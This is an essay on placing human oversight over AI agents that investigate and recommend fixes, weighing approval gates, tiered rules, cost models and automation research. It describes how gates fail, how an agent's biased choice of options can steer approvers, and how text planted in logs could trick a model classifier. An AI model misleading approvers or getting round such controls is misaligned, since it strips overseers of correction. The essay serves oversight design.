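# Where Human Oversight Should Sit When AI Agents Explore and Recommend but Do Not Implement

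## What it means for an agent to explore but not implement

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as search, code and databases. Many organisations let their agents do some things alone but require a person's consent for others. The agent may explore, which means gathering information, testing options and drafting, with no intended effect outside a protected workspace. It may also recommend, which means proposing a specific action for a person or another system to take. It needs a person's consent to implement an action, which means putting it into effect where it changes something other people or systems rely on. The point where the action waits for that consent is an approval gate. Engineers, lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether a gate there is enough and where else human oversight should sit.

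### The arrangement in practice

Repairing faults in large computer systems is a common example. When a website starts returning errors, an on-call engineer reads the logs, checks possible causes against the evidence and applies a fix. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an agent that does everything up to the fix. In its example, an alarm goes off because a service is returning too many server errors. The agent tests one hypothesis after another until it finds that a recent code release has pushed a database past its write limit. It then posts the analysis to the team's chat channel, identifies the code change responsible and suggests either adding database capacity or returning to the earlier version. Someone still has to choose a remedy and apply it. The diagnosis takes about four minutes, though that figure is probably flattering because it comes from a vendor's showcase.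 Such an investigation draws on metrics, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, and reading those records is not meant to alter the service.

Microsoft sells a similar product, Azure SRE Agent, and lets customers choose whether it stops at the recommendation. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) The product's documentation page *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent investigates, identifies a fix and waits for approval. In the page's example, high memory use is slowing a live service. The agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only designated administrators can approve. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service and reports afterwards. The investigation is the same in both modes, and the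 agent reads, without asking, anything it already has permission to read.

Microsoft recommends Review for security alerts and for incidents in live systems, and Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports. It also suggests watching an agent's recommendations in Review for two to four weeks, identifying the patterns that people consistently approve, and switching those to Autonomous. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* calls this "graduated trust" and also mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor. The defaults are less cautious than this advice. A new agent starts in Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task starts in Autonomous, and the agent-wide setting applies only where a plan or task has no setting of its own.

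The gate in Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, based on its own reasoning and the customer's instructions, unless the customer adds separate controls. An email can change what its recipient does next, so some of what passes as exploration here is arguably unapproved implementation. Microsoft reports running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, with more than 35,000 incidents mitigated.

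"Does not implement" can mean two different things, depending on whether the agent has the power to make the change at all. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, puts them on separate levels. At the level it labels A1 an agent can analyse, explain and recommend but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At A2 it can carry out a consequential action, though only after a human approves or some equivalent outside check confirms it. (A3 is autonomous action within set bounds.)

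The AWS agent now works at the second of these levels. By late August 2026 it could execute its own repair plans. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a developer's trial of the feature, reports that an operator must approve every write operation each time. During execution, the agent has permission for only the approved operations. AWS now advertises that the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and that "nothing runs until you approve". At both levels a person must act before a recommendation takes effect, but an engineer who carries out a repair by hand may notice a problem along the way, while one who approves it may only click once.

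Software teams often require human approval at the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that is merged only after someone accepts it. AWS has published a pipeline in which an operations agent diagnoses a fault and a coding agent writes the repair and opens a pull request. A person then approves the request, which triggers the release and is "the only human touchpoint" between detection and repair.

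### Four stages of a task

Early scales of automation ran along a single line from manual to automatic. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level one in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by asking which part of a task the machine performs. They distinguished four stages, which the database incident fills in easily:

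| Stage | What it involves | In the database incident | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering and filtering data | Reading logs, metrics and recent code changes | Agent |
| Information analysis | Combining the data into an assessment | Tracing the errors to the code release | Agent |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing what to do | Proposing more capacity or a return to the old version | Agent, with the engineer making the final choice |
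| Action implementation | Carrying it out | Changing the capacity or restoring the version | Engineer, or agent after approval |

"Explore but do not implement" is therefore an arrangement that automates acquisition, analysis and most of selection, and leaves implementation to a person.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment entirely to a doctor. Within selection, a machine can offer several options, put forward one for approval, or choose one and proceed unless a person objects. In the AWS example, the agent offers two remedies for an engineer to compare, while in the Azure example it proposes one restart for a person to approve or reject. Both products stop before implementation, but the Azure agent has done more of the choosing. The four-stage model alone does not show which stage matters most for safety, but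 later experiments offer evidence on that question.

### Loops and roles

Policy documents more often describe human control in terms of a loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds this language in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. A three-way version became common in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

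When these terms are applied to office software, a human in the loop must approve anything before it is implemented. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. Azure's Review mode puts a person in the loop for infrastructure changes. Autonomous mode is harder to classify because a person who reads that the agent has already restarted a service can object to the next restart but is too late to stop the first. "On the loop" therefore fits only actions slow enough to interrupt.

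DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are no longer useful, partly because a person's position depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, still steers and switches the system on and off. That driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a safe distance. Similarly, the engineer in the incident agent example is in the loop for the repair but outside it for the investigation, where the agent decided which causes to test and which remedies to mention. DiNapoli also objects that "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and ignores the human choices made upstream. DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control", which is roughly control in which a system responds to human reasons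 and its outcomes trace to a person able to understand and answer for them. The criticism seems right when "human in the loop" is treated as a guarantee, but the phrase is still useful as shorthand for a gate before implementation, provided one states which action the gate covers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes finer distinctions, classifying agents by the role left to the user. It describes a hypothetical agent at five levels of autonomy, each time with the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's model, tools and computer are also the same at every level.

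| User's role | Division of work | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on demand | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests queries and summarises reports |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent revises its plan on the user's comments and asks which literature to pursue |
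| Approver | The agent involves the user only when blocked or before consequential actions | The agent displays its plan without inviting comment, then asks for passwords and confirms the report's format |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch the logs or switch it off | The user receives a finished report |

Because the agent's abilities are the same in every row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. Engineers tend to set the level of autonomy in the software around the model, often called the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight and approval gates among the dimensions of harness design, alongside sandboxing (confining the agent to a restricted computing environment) and permissions. *TrustX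 Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts all five roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

An organisation whose agents explore freely but need consent to implement mixes two of these roles. Its staff are observers, or close to it, during exploration and become approvers when an agent asks to implement something. Feng and colleagues are wary of the observer role in general but allow that it may be justified in a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting the outside world, which is what a protected workspace is supposed to provide. They raise two difficulties with the approver role. First, an agent has to know when to ask, and it can be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. Second, users who have stopped paying attention may rubber-stamp requests. They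 add that if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a dangerous result, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### Four places where oversight can sit

Loops and roles describe how involved a person is, but an organisation designing its controls will find it more useful to ask what the person looks at and when. There are four main possibilities.

Before the agent starts, someone decides what it is for, which data and tools it may use, and which actions it may not take. AWS customers define permitted actions for each account and each tool. Under the agentic AI framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, organisations should choose suitable uses and restrict agents' autonomy and access upfront, then define significant checkpoints that need human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic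 AI*. A limit applies to every later action without giving anyone more to read, but whoever sets it has to consider kinds of action rather than particular cases.

A person reads the agent's plan before the agent has carried out much of it. Feng and colleagues' consultant has the most influence at this stage. In the database incident, the person would comment on which causes to investigate and which remedies to consider while there are still several options.

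**The single action.** The person sees an Approve button for a specific operation on a specific target, usually with the agent's reasons. AWS's design guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the agent's actions so far. It also recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

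In a **later audit**, a person uses logs to examine what happened after an action took effect. An audit can lead to a reversal, a correction or a tighter limit next time, but it cannot prevent harm that has already occurred. It can cover every action or only some.

Most organisations will combine these. The AWS guidance sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. AWS argues that uniform oversight either severely slows routine work or leaves serious decisions unchecked. IMDA, the Singapore authority, insists that humans remain accountable but concedes that continuous oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

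### A thousand changes a week

To illustrate the scale problem, suppose an organisation's agents propose 1,000 configuration changes a week. Most resemble the examples AWS gives for its own agent: raising a request limit, adding write capacity to a database, or setting an alarm to sound after 3 failures in 5 minutes instead of 15 failures in 20 minutes. Ten would do serious harm if implemented, for example by taking down a service that customers depend on or exposing their data. Each change takes 10 minutes to review carefully.

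Reviewing everything takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, a week, which is slightly more than four people can do working 40 hours each with no breaks or other duties. Each reviewer gets through 48 proposals in an eight-hour day and meets a harmful one roughly every two days. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time. Harmful proposals may not look unusual, since a change that loosens an alarm has the same form as one that tightens it.

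How well the gate works depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer stops when shown them. If people review all 1,000 changes with a catch rate of *c*, then 10 × (1 − *c*) harmful changes still go live each week, which is one if *c* is 90% and five if it is 50%. Limits set beforehand can reduce the number of harmful proposals below 10. For example, a rule that agents may never touch the login system's alarms removes any harmful proposals of that kind before anyone spends 10 minutes reviewing them.

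The main views differ on where this organisation should spend its people's time. One view is that exploring is usually harmless but implementing is often harmful, so a person should decide on each change before it takes effect. Critics reply that most of the decision has already been made by the time a recommendation is finished, so they would involve people earlier, while the options are still open. Others would let agents implement changes within firm limits, with most of the checking done by an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that permits or blocks proposed actions. Another proposal is approval by sampling, in which people check some of the 1,000 changes and let the rest proceed based on what they find.

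## The case for a human decision before implementation

Supporters of requiring a human decision before implementation argue that an agent's mistakes do more harm when it makes changes than when it investigates. Testing a wrong theory about a database fault wastes a few minutes of computing, but acting on it may take down a service that customers depend on. Supporters are therefore fairly relaxed about what the agent does before the human decision.

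### Why implementation is the place to stop

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this, including the company that deployed the agent, which could have required explicit approval before any purchase. If the agent had only looked up flights, the user could have ignored the results.

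The argument for a human decision before implementation is that a mistake in a draft usually disappears when someone discards the draft, while a mistake in a live system keeps doing damage until someone notices and reverses it. Some of that damage is permanent. An engineer can restore an old alarm setting in seconds but cannot go back and sound an alarm that was missed, and exposed customer data cannot be made private again. An agent may well make most of its mistakes while exploring, and critics dispute how harmless those are, but the argument does not depend on which stage produces more mistakes.

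A gate also lets an organisation benefit from an agent that it does not fully trust. The agent can try far more possibilities than an engineer would have patience for, and it doesn't matter much if many are silly, as long as someone can recognise and decline the bad results. Architecture & Governance's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* states that authority should depend on the action, not on the agent's capability. Its example is a customer service agent that may read a customer's record, draft a reply and propose a payment, but may not delete data. A more capable model would presumably write better replies, but that would not justify letting it delete data.

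A human decision before implementation matters most when nobody knows how reliable the agent is. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent often has to get a long series of steps right, so rare errors add up. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole series succeeds only 82% of the time. Testing every step under every condition is rarely possible, but a person who reviews the result before it is implemented can judge it without knowing how reliable each step is. Shavit and colleagues therefore thought that users and deployers might have to rely more on human approval of high-stakes actions while methods for evaluating agents remained immature.

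Another argument for human approval is that the people affected by a decision can question whoever made it. Suppose one of the 1,000 weekly changes lowers the request limit for a small customer, whose orders then start to fail. If an engineer approved the change, the customer can ask that engineer for the reasons and dispute them, and the engineer can restore the limit. If nobody approved it, the customer may get only a general account of how the system works. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives this argument some support. It lets people demand an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly harms them, and the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) suggests that companies tell customers which decisions an agent may take and whom to contact.

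This argument seems weaker than the one from reversibility, because an organisation could appoint someone to hear complaints about decisions that agents made alone. The gate adds a person who considered the matter before the harm occurred and can say why it seemed acceptable. That advantage disappears if the person clicked Approve without reading. (Whether that person should also take the blame is a separate question.)

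Refusals are useful to the organisation too. If an engineer rejects a change and writes "this alarm protects the payment system", the organisation learns what the agent missed without suffering an outage. At a 90% catch rate, the organisation with 10 harmful proposals a week would collect nine such examples each week. After a month or two it might see that the agent keeps proposing to loosen alarms that rarely sound, and write a rule against it. Without a gate, it would learn the same thing from incidents. AWS recommends recording who made each decision, when and why. The reason matters most, because a click on Deny alone doesn't tell the next engineer why the change was rejected.

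Approvals are much less informative. When a reviewer mistakenly approves a harmful change, the log counts it as a success, so inattentive reviewers make the agent look safer than it is. Microsoft advises switching patterns that people consistently approve to Autonomous mode, but this is a problem because people may consistently approve something harmful. Architecture & Governance warns that the number of approvals alone will not reveal such a failure, and suggests tracking how long decisions take and how often someone reverses them.

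### Who holds this view

Shavit and colleagues applied this view to AI agents early on. They wrote that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of getting them wrong. They called user authorisation a standard way to limit egregious failures. They also suggested that agents "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them, and that some actions, such as controlling weapons, might be off limits altogether.

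They thought approval was difficult to do well. The user needs enough context to understand an action's consequences, and a user with many decisions to make will make each one quickly. They asked whether minimum review times might keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp, but left the question open. They were writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's example of a capable model. Agents have become far more capable since then, which weakens the argument based on frequent mistakes. It barely weakens the argument based on irreversible mistakes, particularly as organisations now give agents larger tasks.

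Microsoft took a related position in September 2026, when it opened a six-week consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI family of models. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes several clauses that bear on implementation:

- A model shows "durable operations", presumably those with lasting effects, to people before running them.
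- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and a model may not continue past it or restart without renewed authorisation.
- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors.
- A model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

The clause on stopping conditions closely resembles the time-outs that Shavit and colleagues proposed. The clause on durable operations is vaguer, because under Hennis's wording a model could arguably comply by showing someone a change and then making it without waiting for approval.

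The draft is also limited to MAI models. It applies wherever customers deploy them, but not to other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. It would therefore cover a product such as Azure SRE Agent only if the product runs on an MAI model. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. When Microsoft published the draft, it said it was not yet using it to train models. Hennis advises buyers to treat the draft as evidence of a vendor's intentions, not as a control. This seems right, because a system that withholds permission to act until someone agrees is more reassuring than a model that is meant to ask first.

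Supporters of a gate also cite Article 14 of the AI Act, which deals with human oversight. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
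- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt safely.

This does not amount to requiring an approval gate, because a person on the loop might satisfy every item without approving anything in advance. The Act requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 is good evidence that EU lawmakers want someone able to refuse, but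 weaker evidence that they want someone to approve each action. It also would not cover most of the 1,000 configuration changes unless the agents served as, for example, a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An organisation planning around Article 14 should take its deadline from the current consolidated text.

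### When a gate pays for itself

The arguments so far show that a gate can prevent harm, but reviewing takes time, and some of the proposals it holds up are good ones. A gate is worth having, in money terms, when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d*

where *p* is the harm rate (the share of proposals that would do serious harm), *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the average loss from a harmful change that goes live, *r* is the cost of reviewing one proposal, and *d* is the average value lost per proposal because the gate delays or refuses good ones.

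In the running example, 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, so *p* is 1%. If each harmful change costs $50,000, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $450 for every proposal reviewed. With a 14% catch rate, the average loss prevented is $70.

Suppose a reviewer costs $90 an hour, so a 10-minute review costs $15. Suppose also that waiting for approval costs an average of $50 per proposal, and that reviewers wrongly reject one in 20 good changes, each worth $200, which adds about $10 per proposal.

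| | 90% catch rate | 14% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per proposal | $450 | $70 |
| Reviewer's time | $15 | $15 |
| Delay and wrongly refused changes | $60 | $60 |
| Net benefit per proposal | $375 | −$5 |
| Net benefit per week | $375,000 | −$5,000 |
| Harmful changes that still go live each week | 1 | 8.6 |

These costs are invented to illustrate the condition. Reviewers' pay is a small part of the total. If it were the only cost, a 3% catch rate would justify the gate. Delay matters more, and its cost varies widely. A change that raises a database's capacity ahead of next month's sale can wait until tomorrow. But if a service is already down and each minute costs $1,000, waiting half an hour for an approver costs $30,000, far more than the $450. A gate on urgent repairs makes sense only if someone can answer almost immediately, or if the wrong repair could be much worse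 than the outage.

The result is just as sensitive to the harm rate. With a 90% catch rate and the costs above, the gate costs more than it saves once fewer than about one proposal in 600 is harmful. An agent could plausibly improve that much, so the condition supports a gate for a particular agent doing particular work, not a permanent one. Supporters can reply that the average loss is hard to know and that rare disasters dominate it. If one harmful change in 1,000 would cost $50 million, that adds $50,000 to the average loss and doubles it. Without a gate, the organisation here would go about two years between such disasters, so a year without one would be little evidence about the risk. A company that could not survive such a disaster could reasonably pay for a gate that looks unprofitable on average.

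The catch rate in the formula should include only harm that nothing else would have stopped. If automated tests would block half of the harmful changes anyway, a reviewer who catches the same half adds nothing. A gate can also pay for itself and still leave the organisation badly exposed. If delay and wrong refusals cost nothing, a 14% catch rate prevents $70 of losses for every $15 spent on reviewing, but harmful changes still cost $430,000 a week. The organisation would then do better to fix the agent or narrow its permissions than to rely on the gate alone.

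### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

The same formula explains why few supporters want a person to approve everything. If someone would notice and undo a harmful change within minutes, it might cost $1,000 instead of $50,000. A 90% catch rate would then save $9 per proposal, which doesn't cover the reviewer's time. The obvious response is to match oversight to risk, as AWS guidance does by requiring approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions. Shavit and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that actions that people can review only afterward should be easier to reverse than those requiring approval.

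*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common way to build in a human decision before implementation. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then pass low-risk actions automatically, and anything that neither set covers goes to a person. This order is sensible because actions that nobody anticipated go to a person by default. Most of the risk lies in the allow rules, since a harmful action that matches one of them proceeds without human review.

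To see how much depends on the sorting, suppose the rules send 100 of the week's 1,000 changes to a person, and that these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewing them takes about 17 hours instead of 167. With a 90% catch rate, reviewers stop 7.2 harmful changes a week on average, compared with 9 if they reviewed everything. On the costs above, the tiered gate is worth $352,500 a week and the full gate $375,000. Full review therefore comes out slightly ahead, but only if people are as attentive over 1,000 changes as over 100. Once their catch rate under full review falls below about 86%, tiering is better. (The comparison is a little unfair to tiering, because it prices every harmful change at $50,000, and sorting by impact should leave mostly the cheaper mistakes unreviewed.)

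If the rules send only 4 of the 10 harmful changes to a person, however, 6.4 go live each week even with the same careful reviewers, because nobody reviews the other 6. Tiering therefore moves much of the human judgment from individual changes to the rules, which someone has to get right before seeing the cases.

Deciding which actions need human review is difficult, and AWS's guidance gives two different answers for low-risk changes. Its page on tiered oversight lets low-risk, reversible actions proceed without human review. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets only read-only operations do so as a baseline, and calls for one reviewer for low-risk writes and stricter approval for payments, data deletion and external communications. An organisation whose agents mostly adjust alarm settings could review almost none of its 1,000 changes under the first page and all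 of them under the second.

Alarm settings also show why reversibility is hard to judge. The risk of loosening an alarm depends on how long a fault could go unnoticed before the old setting is restored, which in turn depends on the service the alarm protects and whether anything else monitors it. A rule based only on the type of operation would miss this and class the change as reversible, because restoring the old number is trivial. AWS suggests combining fixed facts, such as the type of action and its target, with signals about the particular request, such as its timing, its frequency and any recent anomalies. More detail should improve the classification, but Huang and Zhou warn that very fine categories become a maintenance burden. They also note that individually safe actions can be dangerous together. Twenty small increases in database capacity might each be classed as low-risk but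 jointly exhaust a budget.

AWS advises against relying on a language model to separate routine changes from dangerous ones if the model has seen the same untrusted material as the request. An attacker who can plant text in a log file, for example, might cause the model to label a dangerous change as routine. AWS would let fixed rules decide and treat a model's classification as optional input for those rules to re-check. This protects against manipulation, but simple rules leave out context that a model could read, and they will still miss whatever their writers failed to foresee.

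Organisations also loosen tiers over time through standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matches go through without review. AWS accepts these for routine work if each is limited to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and can be audited and withdrawn. For riskier operations, it would rule out standing approvals or require people to reconfirm them on a schedule. For the organisation with 1,000 changes, "add up to 10% write capacity to this database" would be a reasonable standing approval. "Change any alarm" would remove human oversight from a whole class of actions, including any harmful ones. AWS also recommends checking the approval records periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusting the tiers in response. Those records cover only the actions that reached a reviewer, so finding mistakes in the allow rules also requires examining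 some of the changes that nobody approved.

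## The case that the recommendation already settles the decision

Reviewers receive a finished recommendation whether they see all 1,000 changes or only the riskiest 100. By then the agent has chosen which options to examine, which to discard and how to describe the one that remains. Critics argue that whoever makes those choices has largely made the decision.

### One repair out of 200

Suppose an agent investigating a database fault tests 200 possible repairs on a copy of the system and recommends one, adding write capacity. The engineer on call sees the operation, the target, the agent's reasons, and buttons to approve or refuse it. The screen doesn't show the other 199 repairs, so the engineer can refuse the recommended repair but can't pick a better one from among them.

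An engineer may approve a repair she would not have chosen, because approving it only requires that it be better than leaving the fault alone. Suppose leaving the fault until morning would cost $50,000. Adding capacity would end it for $12,000 in extra charges, and reverting to the previous version of the code would end it for $2,000 in lost sales from a new feature. The agent was told to restore the service without withdrawing features, so it discarded the cheaper option and recommended adding capacity. A careful engineer compares $12,000 with $50,000 and approves, and the repair costs the organisation $10,000 more than necessary.

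The catch rate doesn't measure this loss, because adding capacity isn't a harmful change. A reviewer who stopped every harmful proposal would still approve the added capacity, along with any other repair that cost less than $50,000. An agent with a steady bias, for example towards repairs that are easy to test, could therefore shape every outcome without giving the reviewer a good reason to refuse.

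The missing 199 repairs also affect how strong the evidence for the recommended one is. Errors sometimes stop by themselves, so suppose a useless repair has a 1% chance of appearing to work when tested. If the agent had tried only one repair and it passed, that would be fairly good evidence that it works. But if the agent tried 200 and only one really works, about two useless ones will also pass by luck. An agent that picks at random among the repairs that passed will then recommend the real one only about 43% of the time. In both cases, the agent could truthfully report that it tested the repair and the errors stopped. Retesting the few that passed would mostly solve the problem, but an approver who doesn't know about the other 199 tests has no reason to ask for that.

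The argument has limits, because how far a recommendation settles the decision depends on whether the approver could have thought of the better options unaided. An engineer who released the new code an hour ago will think of withdrawing it without prompting, and can ask the agent why it didn't suggest that. Many of the 1,000 weekly changes also have few serious alternatives. If an alarm is too sensitive, it hardly matters whether the new threshold is three failures or four. And an engineer working alone might have tried five repairs, not 200, so a biased agent could still leave the organisation better off than no agent.

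### Where automation does most damage

The case so far rests on logic and invented numbers. Psychologists have also studied which stage of a task causes trouble when it is automated. Their best-known result is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It tested the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The prediction is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

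Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage, covered a later stage, or covered more stages. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with fully manual work at zero, and then by how well people did. Conditions got different performance ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. If the most automated of three conditions beat the other two, and those two did not differ significantly, it was ranked 3 and the others 1.5 each.

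For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, and then averaged the taus across experiments. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher rank on the outcome, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
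| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The first two rows show the lumberjack effect. The evidence for the other two is weaker. Only five of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found that it fell with more automation, and two found that it rose.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for a point where the trade-off worsened, using six experiments in which the less automated system stopped at analysing information and the more automated one also supported the choice of action. In those six, the tau for routine performance rose to .68 and the tau for performance after a failure fell to −.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once a machine does some or all of the choosing for them. They attribute this to people keeping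 a better grasp of the situation when they choose an action themselves, much as people remember words they have produced better than words they have only read.

If that is right, the usual arrangement puts human approval one stage too late. An agent that proposes adding capacity has already moved from analysis to selection. Requiring approval before implementation protects against the agent acting on a bad choice, but it does not keep the engineer practised at choosing. An agent that reported only that "the new release has pushed the database past its write limit" would stay on the safer, analysis side. One that offers two remedies is somewhere in between.

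Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, draw a similar lesson from a wider set of studies. They conclude that automating the gathering of information, its analysis and the implementation of an action brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision itself. If so, having the agent decide and a person implement would be close to the wrong way round. But the 2014 meta-analysis is one of the studies they rely on, so their conclusion isn't independent confirmation. They were also asking what helps people work well with machines, whereas the case for a gate before implementation rests on how much damage a live mistake does.

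The −.90 deserves some suspicion. Judging by the results Onnasch and colleagues list for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both. "Failure" also meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. For an on-call engineer, that is like the agent going offline mid-incident, which tests a different skill from spotting that a working agent has recommended the wrong repair. Some of the experiments did count following bad advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, but the situation awareness result is the weaker of the two negative results.

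### Whether the boundary exists for experts

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, raised a more basic objection in their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. The four show no consistent pattern. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one, didn't change in two, and improved in one, which used airline pilots. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned the ranking method. They accepted that the results might help designers of simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but thought the meta-analysis should have included a warning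 against applying them to complex work.

They then ran their own test, published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They followed procedures for testing pressure-relief valves, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a valve stuck open, and the ideal response was to close a second valve to stop the plant losing coolant. More automation did not make crews significantly worse at dealing with the fault, nor did it have the expected effect on workload. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what was predicted.

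Several of the people behind the meta-analysis disagreed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five criticisms in 2020:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system that was helping the crews did not.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
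- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios to increase statistical power and again found no significant effect on response times or task performance. This partly answers the point about eight crews.

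The first criticism matters most for AI agents. A stuck valve is like a database fault that a working agent helps an engineer fix, and it is unsurprising if more help does no harm there. But an organisation installs an approval gate mainly in case the agent itself is wrong. The simulator study did not test the equivalent case, in which the procedure system gives the crew the wrong step. The meta-analysis contains very little evidence about experts in that position either, so the study's critics can't claim to have settled the question. Wickens and colleagues call it open for real work settings, though they note that aviation accident reports often mention a loss of awareness as a possible cause.

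Current AI agents make these results even harder to apply. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out that generative AI automates all four stages at once, often for people with no training and in any subject. The older experiments used trained operators on narrow tasks. They write that it is an open question whether the effects persist, intensify or change under the new conditions. An engineer who reviews database changes every day is more like the operators in those experiments than a member of the public using a chatbot, but an agent automates far more of the thinking than a procedure system does.

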